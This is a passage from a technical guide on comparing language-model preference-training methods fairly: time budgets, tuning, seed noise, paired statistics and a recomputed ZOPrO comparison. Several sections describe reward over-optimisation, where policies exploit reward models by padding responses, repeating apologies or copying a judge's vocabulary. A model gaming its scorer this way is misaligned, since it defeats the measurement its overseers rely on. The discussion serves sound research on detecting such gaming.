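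The estimate probably doesn't exaggerate PipelineRL's advantage much, because it makes assumptions that favour the baseline. It assumes that the conventional loop switches quickly between generating and updating. If the correction for updates simply divides by eight, it also assumes that 128 GPUs work eight times as fast as 16, although communication usually makes them slower than that. Even if the baseline's true time were 20% shorter than estimated, PipelineRL would still be 1.6 times as fast.

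A reconstructed clock is valid if running at the real speed would have produced the same curve of reward against updates. This is true of a loop that finishes generating before it starts to update, because faster hardware only shortens the wait. In an asynchronous system, speeding up generation relative to updates changes the age of the data the policy trains on, so the old curve no longer applies. Speed also changes the curve when the learning rate depends on elapsed time or when a slow test of generated code counts as a failure.

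Three checks can show whether a reconstruction is accurate:

- Run the baseline on the full hardware for 20 updates from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint, and compare the measured times with the estimates.
- Apply the same procedure to the new method, whose true time is known. If the procedure overestimates that time by 15%, it may well do the same for the baseline.
- Work out how wrong the estimate would have to be to reverse the conclusion. For a twofold speed-up, the baseline's true time would have to be half the estimate. For a 10% speed-up, an error of about 9% would be enough.

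### Tuning and what it costs

A baseline can have enough time and still be weak because of poor settings. The study of dense rewards showed that doubling GRPO's learning rate can improve results as much as a new method. Poor settings are more likely when the time budget changes, since the best learning rate for a 10-hour run may be too low for a 4-hour one. Researchers should at least try the baseline at half its usual peak rate, at the usual rate and at double that rate, all with the fitted schedule. If the highest or lowest of the three does best, they should continue the search in that direction.

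Equal search budgets can mean equal numbers of trials or equal hours. A budget of 40 hours per method allows ten 4-hour trials of the new method from the first example, but only four 10-hour trials of the baseline. Once the baseline's schedule fits the 4-hour budget, the baseline can also have ten trials.

Running more trials raises the best score partly through luck. If ten settings are equally good and scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of ten will be about 0.03 above the average, and the best of four about 0.02 above it. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting only those runs removes this advantage.

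*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) measures the resources used by a search. It compares GRPO with *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT), which samples responses from the starting model, keeps the correct ones, and trains on them. The study trains adapters for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles with exact answers, so again there are no learned preferences.

RFT had a search over three learning rates and three numbers of epochs for each of three prompt sets, 27 runs in total. GRPO used a published recipe with no search. Hours in the table are GPU-hours. Training covers three seeds, and the search covers the eight settings that lost:

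| Prompts | RFT accuracy | RFT training | RFT search | GRPO accuracy | GRPO training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 21.3 | 30.1 | 74.3% | 15.5 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 7.0 | 22.1 | 78.8% | 27.1 |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9% | 5.9 | 18.5 | 77.8% | 25.1 |

Tuning only RFT makes sense here because GRPO still won, so its lead of 8 to 11 points can't be due to a neglected baseline. If RFT had won, its 27-run search might have been the reason. The search was not very precise, however, because it ranked settings on 100 problems, where a single score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the best settings were often only a point or two apart.

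On mixed prompts, RFT trained for about a quarter as long as GRPO, but it used slightly more GPU-hours in total when the search for its settings is included. The RFT figures leave out the initial sampling, which all the RFT runs shared, while the GRPO figures include all of its sampling. Hours spent on rejected settings don't improve the final policy, so they belong on a separate line, like other one-off work. GRPO needed no search in this study only because other researchers had already found its recipe.

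On the two harder prompt sets, RFT had the same chance as GRPO to find good settings but much less training time. More passes over the same responses would probably not have helped, because in five of six cases training for eight epochs scored lower than training for four. Fresh responses did help on the prompts that the starting model sometimes solves. Chaudhry ran three rounds of RFT on these prompts, sampling new responses from the latest policy each time. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, and training took 8.0 GPU-hours. A time-matched version would continue these rounds until it had used 25.1 GPU-hours, the same as GRPO.

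### Equal information

Two methods can have the same hours and equally good settings while one of them learns from something the other never sees. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, give an example that does use human-preference methods. DDO-RM takes several candidate responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and works out how likely each one should become:

new share ∝ current share × e^(reward × step size)

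It then trains the policy to match those shares. If two candidates start at 50% each, with rewards one point apart and a step size of 1, the better one's target is 73%. DPO would train only on which of the two the annotator preferred, not on how much better it was.

A 410-million-parameter model trained with DDO-RM gave the preferred response the higher score in 56.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 52.4% when trained with DPO, averaged over three seeds. Guessing would give 50%. The difference could come from the way DDO-RM updates the policy or just from its access to a reward model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and say a fairer comparison would be with PPO, using the same reward model, the same prompts and an equal amount of generation.

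If the reward model was trained only on the pairs that DPO also uses, it adds no new information about what people prefer, and counting its training time is enough for a fair comparison. If it was trained on other data, DPO is at a disadvantage that extra training time can't remove. Using the reward model to label the preferred response in each of DPO's pairs can give DPO the same information.

TRAPO's results show how much the choice of baseline can change a reported gain. TRAPO averaged 56.6% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, 6.2 points above GRPO, but GRPO was not trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. TRAPO's lead over the two-stage baseline, which was trained on them, was 2.3 points. Its lead over LUFFY, which adds one of those solutions to each group of GRPO's responses, was only 1.1 points, and LUFFY took 81 hours on eight GPUs compared with 89 for TRAPO.

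## Checking that a difference in reward is real

A gap between two methods' reward curves can mislead even when both methods had the same number of hours, equally good settings and the same information. One method may only be exploiting the reward model faster, or the gap may be no larger than the gap between two runs of the same method.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it scores some responses too highly, and training steers the policy towards them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. Because apologies earned extra reward, the policy kept producing them until training collapsed. *Over-optimisation* means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

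The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for so many checkpoints would have been too expensive, so they let a 6-billion-parameter reward model stand in for people. This *gold* model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller *proxy* reward models learned from the labels. PPO then trained a policy against a proxy, with no KL penalty, while the gold model scored the results. The gold reward rose and then fell along a curve of the form

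gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted constants. The KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates.

With this, we can sketch the curve against time. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.4, and the proxy's score rises by the same amount as d. A fast method raises d by 1 per hour and a slow one by 0.5 per hour.

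| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, proxy gain | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Slow method, proxy gain | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Fast method, gold gain | 1.45 | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.09 | 0.07 |
| Slow method, gold gain | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.70 |

The fast method's gain in proxy score is always twice the slow method's. But it leads on gold score for only about six hours, and after twelve it has lost nearly all of its gain on that measure. Its speed is still useful, because it reaches the peak gold score of 1.79 after 4.5 hours instead of nine. However, someone who saw only the proxy scores wouldn't know when to stop. Real methods may also follow different curves, in which case the method whose proxy score rises faster may have the lower gold peak.

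DPO can also over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Rewards from answer checkers can be over-optimised as well. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training with automatic checks, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

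### What to record at each time point

Each saved checkpoint needs a score from a second scorer. This scorer should be trained on different data from the first and preferably belong to a different model family, because otherwise it may make the same mistakes.

Even a second score that stays flat while the reward rises can be a warning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from prompt rewriting, where no weights change. A new prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects did not improve.

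Wahi points out that the difference between the two scores depends on each scorer's units and zero point. Plotting the two gains as separate curves, rather than plotting their difference, avoids this problem.

The win rate should come from the same judge and the same fixed set of opposing responses at every checkpoint. With 600 comparisons and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so small changes between checkpoints are probably noise.

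KL divergence helps in comparing checkpoints from one method but is a poor way to compare different methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tested *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This method improved the gold reward with far less KL divergence than PPO. They also found that a KL penalty affected the gold reward much like early stopping, though they caution that this may depend on the settings.

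The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that padding responses is a common way to exploit a scorer. If win rate and response length rise together, one check is to recompute the win rate using only pairs of similar length. Penalising length during training isn't a complete remedy, since in the study of DPO-type methods a length correction didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

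### REBEL: similar rewards, different win rates

A 2024 study of learned preferences shows how little the reward score alone can reveal. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with ones that people had written. Iterative DPO in their study is online DPO with a reward model choosing the better response. These are the results for models with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds:

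| Method | Reward-model score | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.38 | 28.2% | – |
| DPO | 2.40 | 53.7% | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 2.37 | 63.1% | 28.1 |
| PPO | 2.37 | 67.4% | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 2.44 | 70.2% | 29.0 |

The four trained models' reward scores differ by at most 0.07, but their win rates differ by up to 16.5 points. DPO scored slightly higher than PPO on the reward model, but its win rate was 13.7 points lower and it had moved more than twice as far from the starting model. With 1.4 billion parameters, however, DPO's reward score was far below PPO's (0.10 against 1.74), yet its win rate was only 9 points lower.

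DPO never trained against the reward model, so it can't have learned to exploit it directly. But if the reward model learned from the same preference pairs as DPO, both may have picked up the same quirks. DPO also trained on the preference dataset, while the online methods trained on the dataset of human-written summaries, so the difference in win rate isn't due to the algorithms alone.

REBEL's lead over PPO is less certain than DPO's deficit. The reported standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 5.8 points for the 2.8-point lead.

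Gao, Chang and colleagues also measured time and peak memory for a batch of 512 prompts, averaged over 100 batches on A6000 GPUs. The time covered generation and policy updates. PPO, RLOO with four responses per prompt, and REBEL had the three highest win rates. Of these, REBEL took the least time and memory. DPO needed less of both than REBEL, but had a lower win rate than all three.

Ordering the methods this way keeps a fast but weak method from looking best, and it comes close to a fixed-target comparison. It would be one if every method needed the same number of batches to reach its final win rate, but the measurement doesn't show that they did. The study also reports RLOO's win rates only for 6.9-billion-parameter models, and these come from Ahmadian and colleagues' paper. RLOO's place in the order therefore seems to combine a win rate from one set of models with times from another.

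### S2T-RLHF: training reward is a diagnostic

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed how PPO uses a learned reward by dividing the score for a whole response among its sentences, and then among the tokens in each sentence. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model against a 2-billion-parameter reward model and evaluated it with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and GPT-4o-mini.

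S2T-RLHF earned higher rewards than its rivals during training. The S2T-RLHF paper warns that these reward curves show how a method interacts with the training signal and don't measure performance, since differences between them may not carry over to final preferences. The paper's results support this. On the dialogue data used for training, the larger reward model preferred S2T-RLHF in 45.8% of comparisons with SCAR, a rival that gives each token its own credit, and preferred SCAR in 44.1%. On AdvBench, a set of adversarial prompts, SCAR won by 49.6% to 44.4%.

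All methods were trained for the same number of steps, but a step took 21.18 seconds with S2T-RLHF, 11.67 with ordinary PPO and 26.98 with SCAR. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won about 53% of its comparisons with PPO and lost 36.5%. In the same amount of time, PPO could have made 1.8 times as many updates as S2T-RLHF. The extra updates might have narrowed the gap, or widened it if PPO had begun to over-optimise. S2T-RLHF could also have made more updates than SCAR in the same time.

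### How much reward the preference data can support

If two methods train against the same reward model, the faster one can't escape the limits of the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a rule for those limits:

achievable true gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy. When K is small, letting the policy move further raises the achievable gain. Once K exceeds roughly log M, only more comparisons increase it, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

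The gain grows slowly with more data because of the logarithm. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 would raise it by about 11%.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they took the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 responses. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were noise-free, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. It fitted far better than M or √M, but was harder to distinguish from log M, which fitted the smallest proxy about equally well.

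The experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model and didn't train a policy, so we don't yet know how closely PPO or DPO follows the rule. PPO also uses more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so log M shouldn't be used as a literal KL limit for PPO. Still, the rule suggests that a long comparison of two methods on a small preference dataset may mostly measure how fast each reaches the same limit.

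### Noise between runs

A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data and the sampling of responses. Changing only the seed shows how much results vary by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this for adapters and found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

The spread depends on the task and model. In reinforcement learning on code with automatic tests, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and around 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion one. Other set-ups vary by several points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level, a rough rule is

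seeds per method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between seeds ÷ true difference)²

If the standard deviation of reward across seeds is 1 point, detecting a 1-point difference between methods takes about 16 seeds per method. If it is 5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 100. An estimate of the standard deviation from only a few seeds is uncertain. With three seeds, the true value could plausibly be between half and six times the estimate.

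Evaluating every policy on the same prompts removes another source of noise. Suppose rewards vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and two policies' rewards on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8. The difference in mean reward has a standard error of 0.063 if each policy is evaluated on its own 500 prompts, but 0.028 if both are evaluated on the same 500. Getting the same precision with separate prompts would take 2,500 per policy.

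Several responses to one prompt are not independent, so the calculation should first average their rewards or resample whole prompts. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes standard errors that account for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation code reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Very small prompt sets are risky whichever formula is used. Verma describes a ranking from 36 samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

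### A paired comparison with five seeds

Pairing also works for training runs. Two methods can share a seed, and with it the order of prompts, so that a lucky or unlucky order affects both. The made-up results below are reward gains after four hours, from a scorer that played no part in training:

| Seed | New method | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
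| 3 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.0255. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.0114. For five pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way (1.96 is right only for large samples), so it runs from 0.018 to 0.082. The new method's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

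If the experimenter ignored the pairs, the standard error would be 0.034 and the interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.13, which includes zero, because the variation between seeds would hide the difference between methods. The experimenter should decide to pair the runs before seeing the results. Pairing helps less if the runs soon diverge, as they may when each policy generates its own training data.

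The calculation assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, and five values are too few to confirm this. A test without that assumption flips the signs of the differences in every possible way and counts how often the mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. Five differences have 32 sign patterns, and only two (all positive and all negative) give a mean that far from zero, so the p-value is 2 in 32, or 0.06. This test can't give a p-value below 0.05 with five pairs, but it can with six.

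*PolicyLong* (2026), a study of training data for long texts, reports a paired comparison of this kind over three seeds. Its method led by 1.67 points, with a 95% interval of 1.19 to 2.14. Three pairs were enough because the lead was more than ten times the standard deviation between seeds.

### Intervals for speed-ups

A speed-up needs an interval too. Suppose the same ten runs reach a gain of 0.40 after these times:

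| Seed | New method | Baseline | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 h | 3.0 h | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.6 h | 2.6 h | 1.63 |
| 3 | 2.9 h | 3.5 h | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.8 h | 2.7 h | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.4 h | 3.1 h | 1.29 |

The average speed-up is 1.42, calculated from logarithms so that "twice as fast" and "half as fast" cancel out. One way to build an interval is to draw five pairs at random from the five, allowing repeats, and recompute the average. Across all possible draws, the middle 95% of averages run from 1.28 to 1.55, but this method gives intervals that are too narrow with so few pairs. Applying the calculation from the previous example to the logarithms gives a safer interval of 1.22 to 1.65.

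Each draw must take whole runs. Checkpoints from the same run are far from independent, since a run that starts badly tends to stay behind. With 50 checkpoints per run, treating each one as a separate observation could make the interval about seven times too narrow.

Some runs never reach the target. Suppose the baseline's third run had stopped at four hours without reaching it. The speed-up for that pair would be unknown but at least 4.0 ÷ 2.9, or 1.38. The median of the five speed-ups would be 1.50 whatever the missing value was, so the median is a better summary than the mean here. If both runs in a pair fail, their ratio could be anything, and the paper should report how many runs of each method succeeded.

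Failed runs can also leave an interval with no upper limit. If only two of a method's five runs succeed, about 8% of random draws contain no successes, and the estimated time to target in those draws is infinite. A 95% interval leaves out only the top 2.5% of draws, so it can't exclude all of the infinite estimates.

### Showing that two methods are equal

A claim such as "the same reward in half the time" needs evidence that the rewards are the same. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small, noisy experiment will usually fail to find one.

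An *equivalence test* starts with a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. Two methods count as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. Suppose the five differences above had averaged 0.005 with the same standard error. The 90% interval would run from −0.019 to 0.029, which would show equivalence within a margin of 0.03 but not 0.02. Because any two methods would count as equivalent under a wide enough margin, the experimenter has to fix it in advance, as Singh and colleagues did in their preregistered plans.

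It also helps to compare the baseline with itself, using two sets of seeds. If the analysis shows a clear difference there, something is wrong with the seeds, the evaluation or the statistics.

### Many comparisons

With a threshold of 0.05, a test shows a difference between identical methods 5% of the time. Across 19 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 62%. Comparing two methods at ten time budgets with three scorers takes 30 tests, though these aren't independent. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids most of the problem.

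When several comparisons matter equally, the *Bonferroni* correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, m. *Holm's* method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ m, the next with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results, which suits a broad search for promising methods. The evalci library corrects across every pair of models, including pairs an author might leave out of the paper.

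*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) shows how much a correction can change. Li put 51 training algorithms into one framework with the same data handling and optimiser, so offline methods differed mainly in their loss formula. About 240 runs took around 235 GPU-hours, including evaluation. The models learned from preference pairs they had generated themselves on school mathematics problems, and Li measured the accuracy of their answers. The results therefore concern preference losses but not human preferences or learned rewards.

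One part of the study compared DPO with 19 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five seeds each. The corrected threshold was 0.05 ÷ 19, or 0.0026. These are the four variants with the smallest p-values:

| Variant | Difference from DPO | p-value | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | −11.5 points | Below 0.0001 | Yes, worse |
| ORPO | +4.1 | 0.013 | No |
| DPOP | +3.9 | 0.019 | No |
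| AlphaPO | −8.1 | 0.020 | No |

No variant significantly beat DPO. Holm's method and Benjamini–Hochberg would give the same result. Without a correction, a paper about ORPO alone could have reported a significant gain.

The evidence doesn't support Li's conclusion that changes to the loss bring negligible gains. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. A variant with the same spread would need a true lead of more than seven points to have an 80% chance of passing the corrected test, so Li's statement that five seeds give 80% power to detect a one-point effect can't be right for these data. ORPO may well be better than DPO here, and a new experiment with more seeds and only those two methods could settle it.

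The code that shuffled the data ignored the seed and always used the same order. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended with exactly the same training loss, so it is unclear what the spread in their accuracies measures. After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods at this size with three seeds each. Their ranking stayed the same, but SimPO's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. Checking that two seeds produce different first batches would catch such a fault within minutes.

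### Rankings that change with model size

Li also compared methods across model sizes. IPO and KTO are variants of DPO. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. Li's main scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while the last column also accepts answers in other formats:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
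| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – | – |

SimPO came last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion parameters. Adapters and full training gave similar results at 3 billion parameters, so the change in rank probably didn't come from training only adapters in the largest models.

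The scoring method explains more of the difference. When answers in any format count, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters and SimPO drops to fourth of five. SimPO seems to have improved the largest model's formatting more than its ability to solve problems. Formatting also accounts for the low scores at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scored 10.7% when only the required format counted and 62.9% when any format did.

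The 7-billion-parameter results also predate the fix to the seeds, so each is effectively a single run. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at this size is about as large as the standard deviation of DPO's accuracy at 3 billion parameters, which Li estimated from only two seeds.

The ranking depended on the test as well. The five methods that Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters differed by 19.3 points on school mathematics but by only 0.54 points on harder competition problems. With 5,000 problems, a single score near 27% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order on the harder test is very weak evidence that one method is better than another.

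None of these rankings compares the methods at equal time. At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO on school mathematics, but it used 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO.

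## A published comparison recomputed: zeroth-order training against PPO and RLOO

Few papers on preference optimisation report reward, time, reward per unit of time and peak memory side by side. Galatolo and colleagues do so for ZOPrO, their zeroth-order method, and compare it with PPO and RLOO on learned rewards. They conclude that ZOPrO can compete with RLOO if it takes enough steps. They report enough numbers for readers to check much of this by hand.

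### How ZOPrO picks its directions

ZOPrO applies SPSA to RLOO's objective but doesn't choose its directions entirely at random. To find better ones, Galatolo and colleagues first trained models with online DPO and RLOO and tracked how the weights changed between iterations. They report that each change in the policy resembled the one before and was nearly perpendicular to the change in the reward model. ZOPrO therefore uses

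direction = α × previous policy change + √(1 − α²) × random part

At each step, ZOPrO tests a direction that combines the previous policy change, weighted by α, with a random direction. It first removes any component of the random direction that lies along the reward model's latest change, then scales what remains to the length of the previous policy change. In each iteration, α starts at 1 and falls to 0. When α is 1, a step only tests whether to go further along the previous policy change or back along it. When α is 0.6, the direction is 0.6 times the previous policy change plus 0.8 times the random one.

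Reusing the previous change could help a lot. The policy's adapters have about 45 million weights, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.00015 with the gradient. A previous change with a cosine similarity of only 0.01 would be more than 60 times as well aligned.

Removing the reward model's direction can change very little, because it removes only one of 45 million dimensions. Two unrelated vectors with that many entries are nearly perpendicular, which could explain the right angle between the two models' changes, but Galatolo and colleagues attribute it to the models' different training objectives.

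### The table and its rates

The experiments train adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on four A100 GPUs with 40 GB each. The tasks are conversation, summarising Reddit posts, and translating English into German. Each method runs for one iteration from the same starting point. The last column recomputes each rate from the gain and the time:

| Task | Method | Reward gain | Minutes | Reported rate | Recomputed rate per minute |
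|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | PPO | −0.40 | 330 | −0.0012 | −0.0012 |
| | RLOO | +0.50 | 300 | +0.0017 | +0.0017 |
| | ZOPrO | +0.25 | 80 | +0.0031 | +0.0031 |
| Summarisation | PPO | +0.70 | 49 | +0.014 | +0.0143 |
| | RLOO | +0.15 | 42 | +0.0035 | +0.0036 |
| | ZOPrO | +0.17 | 14 | +0.012 | +0.0121 |
| Translation | PPO | +0.11 | 75 | +0.0015 | +0.0015 |
| | RLOO | +0.20 | 36 | +0.005 | +0.0056 |
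| | ZOPrO | +0.15 | 6 | +0.025 | +0.0250 |

Peak memory was 18 GB for PPO, 18.5 GB for RLOO and 12 GB for ZOPrO.

The reported rates are right apart from rounding. ZOPrO has the highest rate in conversation (1.9 times RLOO's) and in translation (4.5 times RLOO's). In summarisation, PPO's rate is 18% higher than ZOPrO's.

ZOPrO is the fastest method on every task and has the second-highest reward gain on each. Galatolo and colleagues also describe it as the fastest, but they understate its gain by calling it the lowest at the end of the iteration. PPO had the lowest gain in conversation and translation, and RLOO had the lowest in summarisation.

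PPO's negative rate in conversation is hard to interpret. If PPO had lost the same 0.4 in half the time, its rate would have been −0.0024. That looks worse, even though the policy would be equally bad and the run would have used fewer GPU-hours. Reporting only that PPO lost reward is clearer.

### Who was ahead when ZOPrO finished

In conversation, RLOO gained 0.50 in 300 minutes and ZOPrO gained 0.25 in 80. ZOPrO's average rate is nearly twice as high, but someone with 80 minutes needs to know how much RLOO had gained by then, which depends on the shape of its curve:

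| How RLOO's reward might have risen | RLOO's gain after 80 minutes |
|---|---|
| Slowly at first, in proportion to the square of time | 0.04 |
| In a straight line | 0.13 |
| Flattening, 89% of the way to its ceiling by the end | 0.25 |
| Flattening early, 99% of the way to its ceiling by the end | 0.37 |

RLOO matches ZOPrO if half of RLOO's gain came in the first 27% of its run. The third row shows that this requires only moderate flattening, which is common in training. We therefore can't tell from the average rates which method was ahead.

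The same calculation works for the other pairings:

| Task and rival | ZOPrO's time as a share of the rival's | Share of the rival's final gain needed by then to be level |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, RLOO | 27% | 50% |
| Conversation, PPO | 24% | PPO lost reward |
| Summarisation, RLOO | 33% | 113% |
| Summarisation, PPO | 29% | 24% |
| Translation, RLOO | 17% | 75% |
| Translation, PPO | 8% | 136% |

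In three of these pairings (PPO in conversation and translation, and RLOO in summarisation), ZOPrO gained more reward than the other method did in a much longer run. The other method could have been ahead earlier only if its reward had risen above its final level and then fallen. ZOPrO was probably ahead of RLOO in translation, since RLOO would have needed to make three quarters of its gain in the first sixth of its run to match it. PPO was probably ahead in summarisation, because if its reward rose at a constant rate, it was at 0.20 after 14 minutes, compared with 0.17 for ZOPrO.

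These conclusions assume that the reported gains are accurate, but each gain is a single number with no measure of variation between seeds. ZOPrO's lead of 0.02 over RLOO in summarisation could easily be noise. Its lead over RLOO in average rate is less sensitive to errors in the gains. In translation, ZOPrO's true gain would have to be below 0.033, rather than the reported 0.15, for RLOO's reported rate to be higher.

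### "RLOO adjusted by time"

Galatolo and colleagues include a curve labelled "RLOO adjusted by time" in their plot of reward in the conversation task. They describe it in the text as RLOO with its horizontal axis adjusted to match the time of their method, ZOPrO, and in the caption as RLOO's performance if it had the same training time. These descriptions fit three different procedures.

RLOO's curve may have been stretched. If the original axis counts steps and both methods ran the same number, each RLOO step took 3.75 times as long as a ZOPrO step. Stretching RLOO's curve by that factor lines up ZOPrO's last point with RLOO's reward after 27% of its run. This has the same effect as cutting RLOO's curve at 80 minutes, when its learning rate was still at 73% of its peak.

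Alternatively, they may have rescaled RLOO's whole run to fit into 80 minutes. RLOO would then appear to gain 0.50 by the time ZOPrO gains 0.25, as if it ran 3.75 times as fast as it did. The text could mean this, but the caption doesn't fit this reading, and the plot would make ZOPrO look worse rather than competitive.

The caption could also describe a new RLOO run planned for 80 minutes, with the learning rate reaching zero at the end. That run would be the most useful baseline of the three, but the text mentions only a change to the axis.

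Stretching is the most likely interpretation, and it gives a reasonable comparison at 80 minutes. However, smoothing both curves over the same number of steps would delay RLOO's curve 3.75 times as much as ZOPrO's.

ZOPrO might match RLOO if it ran for more steps. To gain 0.50 by 300 minutes, it would need another 0.25 in the remaining 220 minutes, which requires only 36% of its average rate over the first 80 minutes. But a single iteration can't show whether ZOPrO would keep improving for that long.

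### Where the speed came from

ZOPrO's iterations were three to six times as fast as RLOO's, and skipping the backward pass can't explain most of that speedup. For each response, RLOO does about as much arithmetic as six forward passes and ZOPrO does at least as much as five, and both also spend time generating the responses.

The paper's appendix reports that one iteration of DPO on the conversation task, presumably using the online version from the rest of the study, took 109 minutes. Online DPO generates responses and uses backpropagation, yet it took only 36% longer than ZOPrO, while RLOO took 275% longer, so most of RLOO's extra time must have another cause.

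The way each method handled its batches may be part of the explanation. All used batches of 64, but ZOPrO processed each batch at once, while RLOO and DPO split it into smaller pieces and added up the gradients. RLOO's memory peaked at 18.5 GB on 40 GB GPUs, so larger pieces might have fitted and run faster. But DPO also split its batches, so splitting can't explain everything. RLOO may also have sampled more responses per prompt or made several passes over each batch.

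Galatolo and colleagues left online DPO out of the reward comparison because its objective differs from that of the other methods. But the same reward model could score online DPO's responses. A reward gain of 0.34 would have given online DPO the same average rate as ZOPrO.

Software can change the ratio too. In *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Li and Ding (2026) ran an existing zeroth-order method, LoZO, through an inference engine. Across 15 models, their steps were 2.1 to 9.9 times as fast as those of LoZO's released code. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they cut a step from 911 to 98 milliseconds by applying each shift as a small add-on instead of rewriting the weights, and by skipping padding. Accuracy during training stayed close to that of the original code.

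Most of their tests involve classification, so they provide little evidence about preference training. ZOPrO already changes only small adapters, so rewriting weights probably takes little of its time. An inference engine would help mainly by speeding up generation, which would also help RLOO.

If generation took 200 of RLOO's 300 minutes, an engine that made generation five times as fast would cut the total to 140 minutes. With the same engine, ZOPrO would need 32 minutes if generation took 60 of its 80 minutes, and its speed advantage over RLOO would grow from 3.75 to 4.4 times. If generation took only 20 of the 80 minutes, ZOPrO would need 64 minutes, and the advantage would shrink to 2.2 times.

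Response length matters for the same reason. Galatolo and colleagues capped responses at 53 tokens (about 40 words), which is short for a conversational assistant. With longer responses, generation would probably take more of both methods' time.

### Memory, tuning and evaluation

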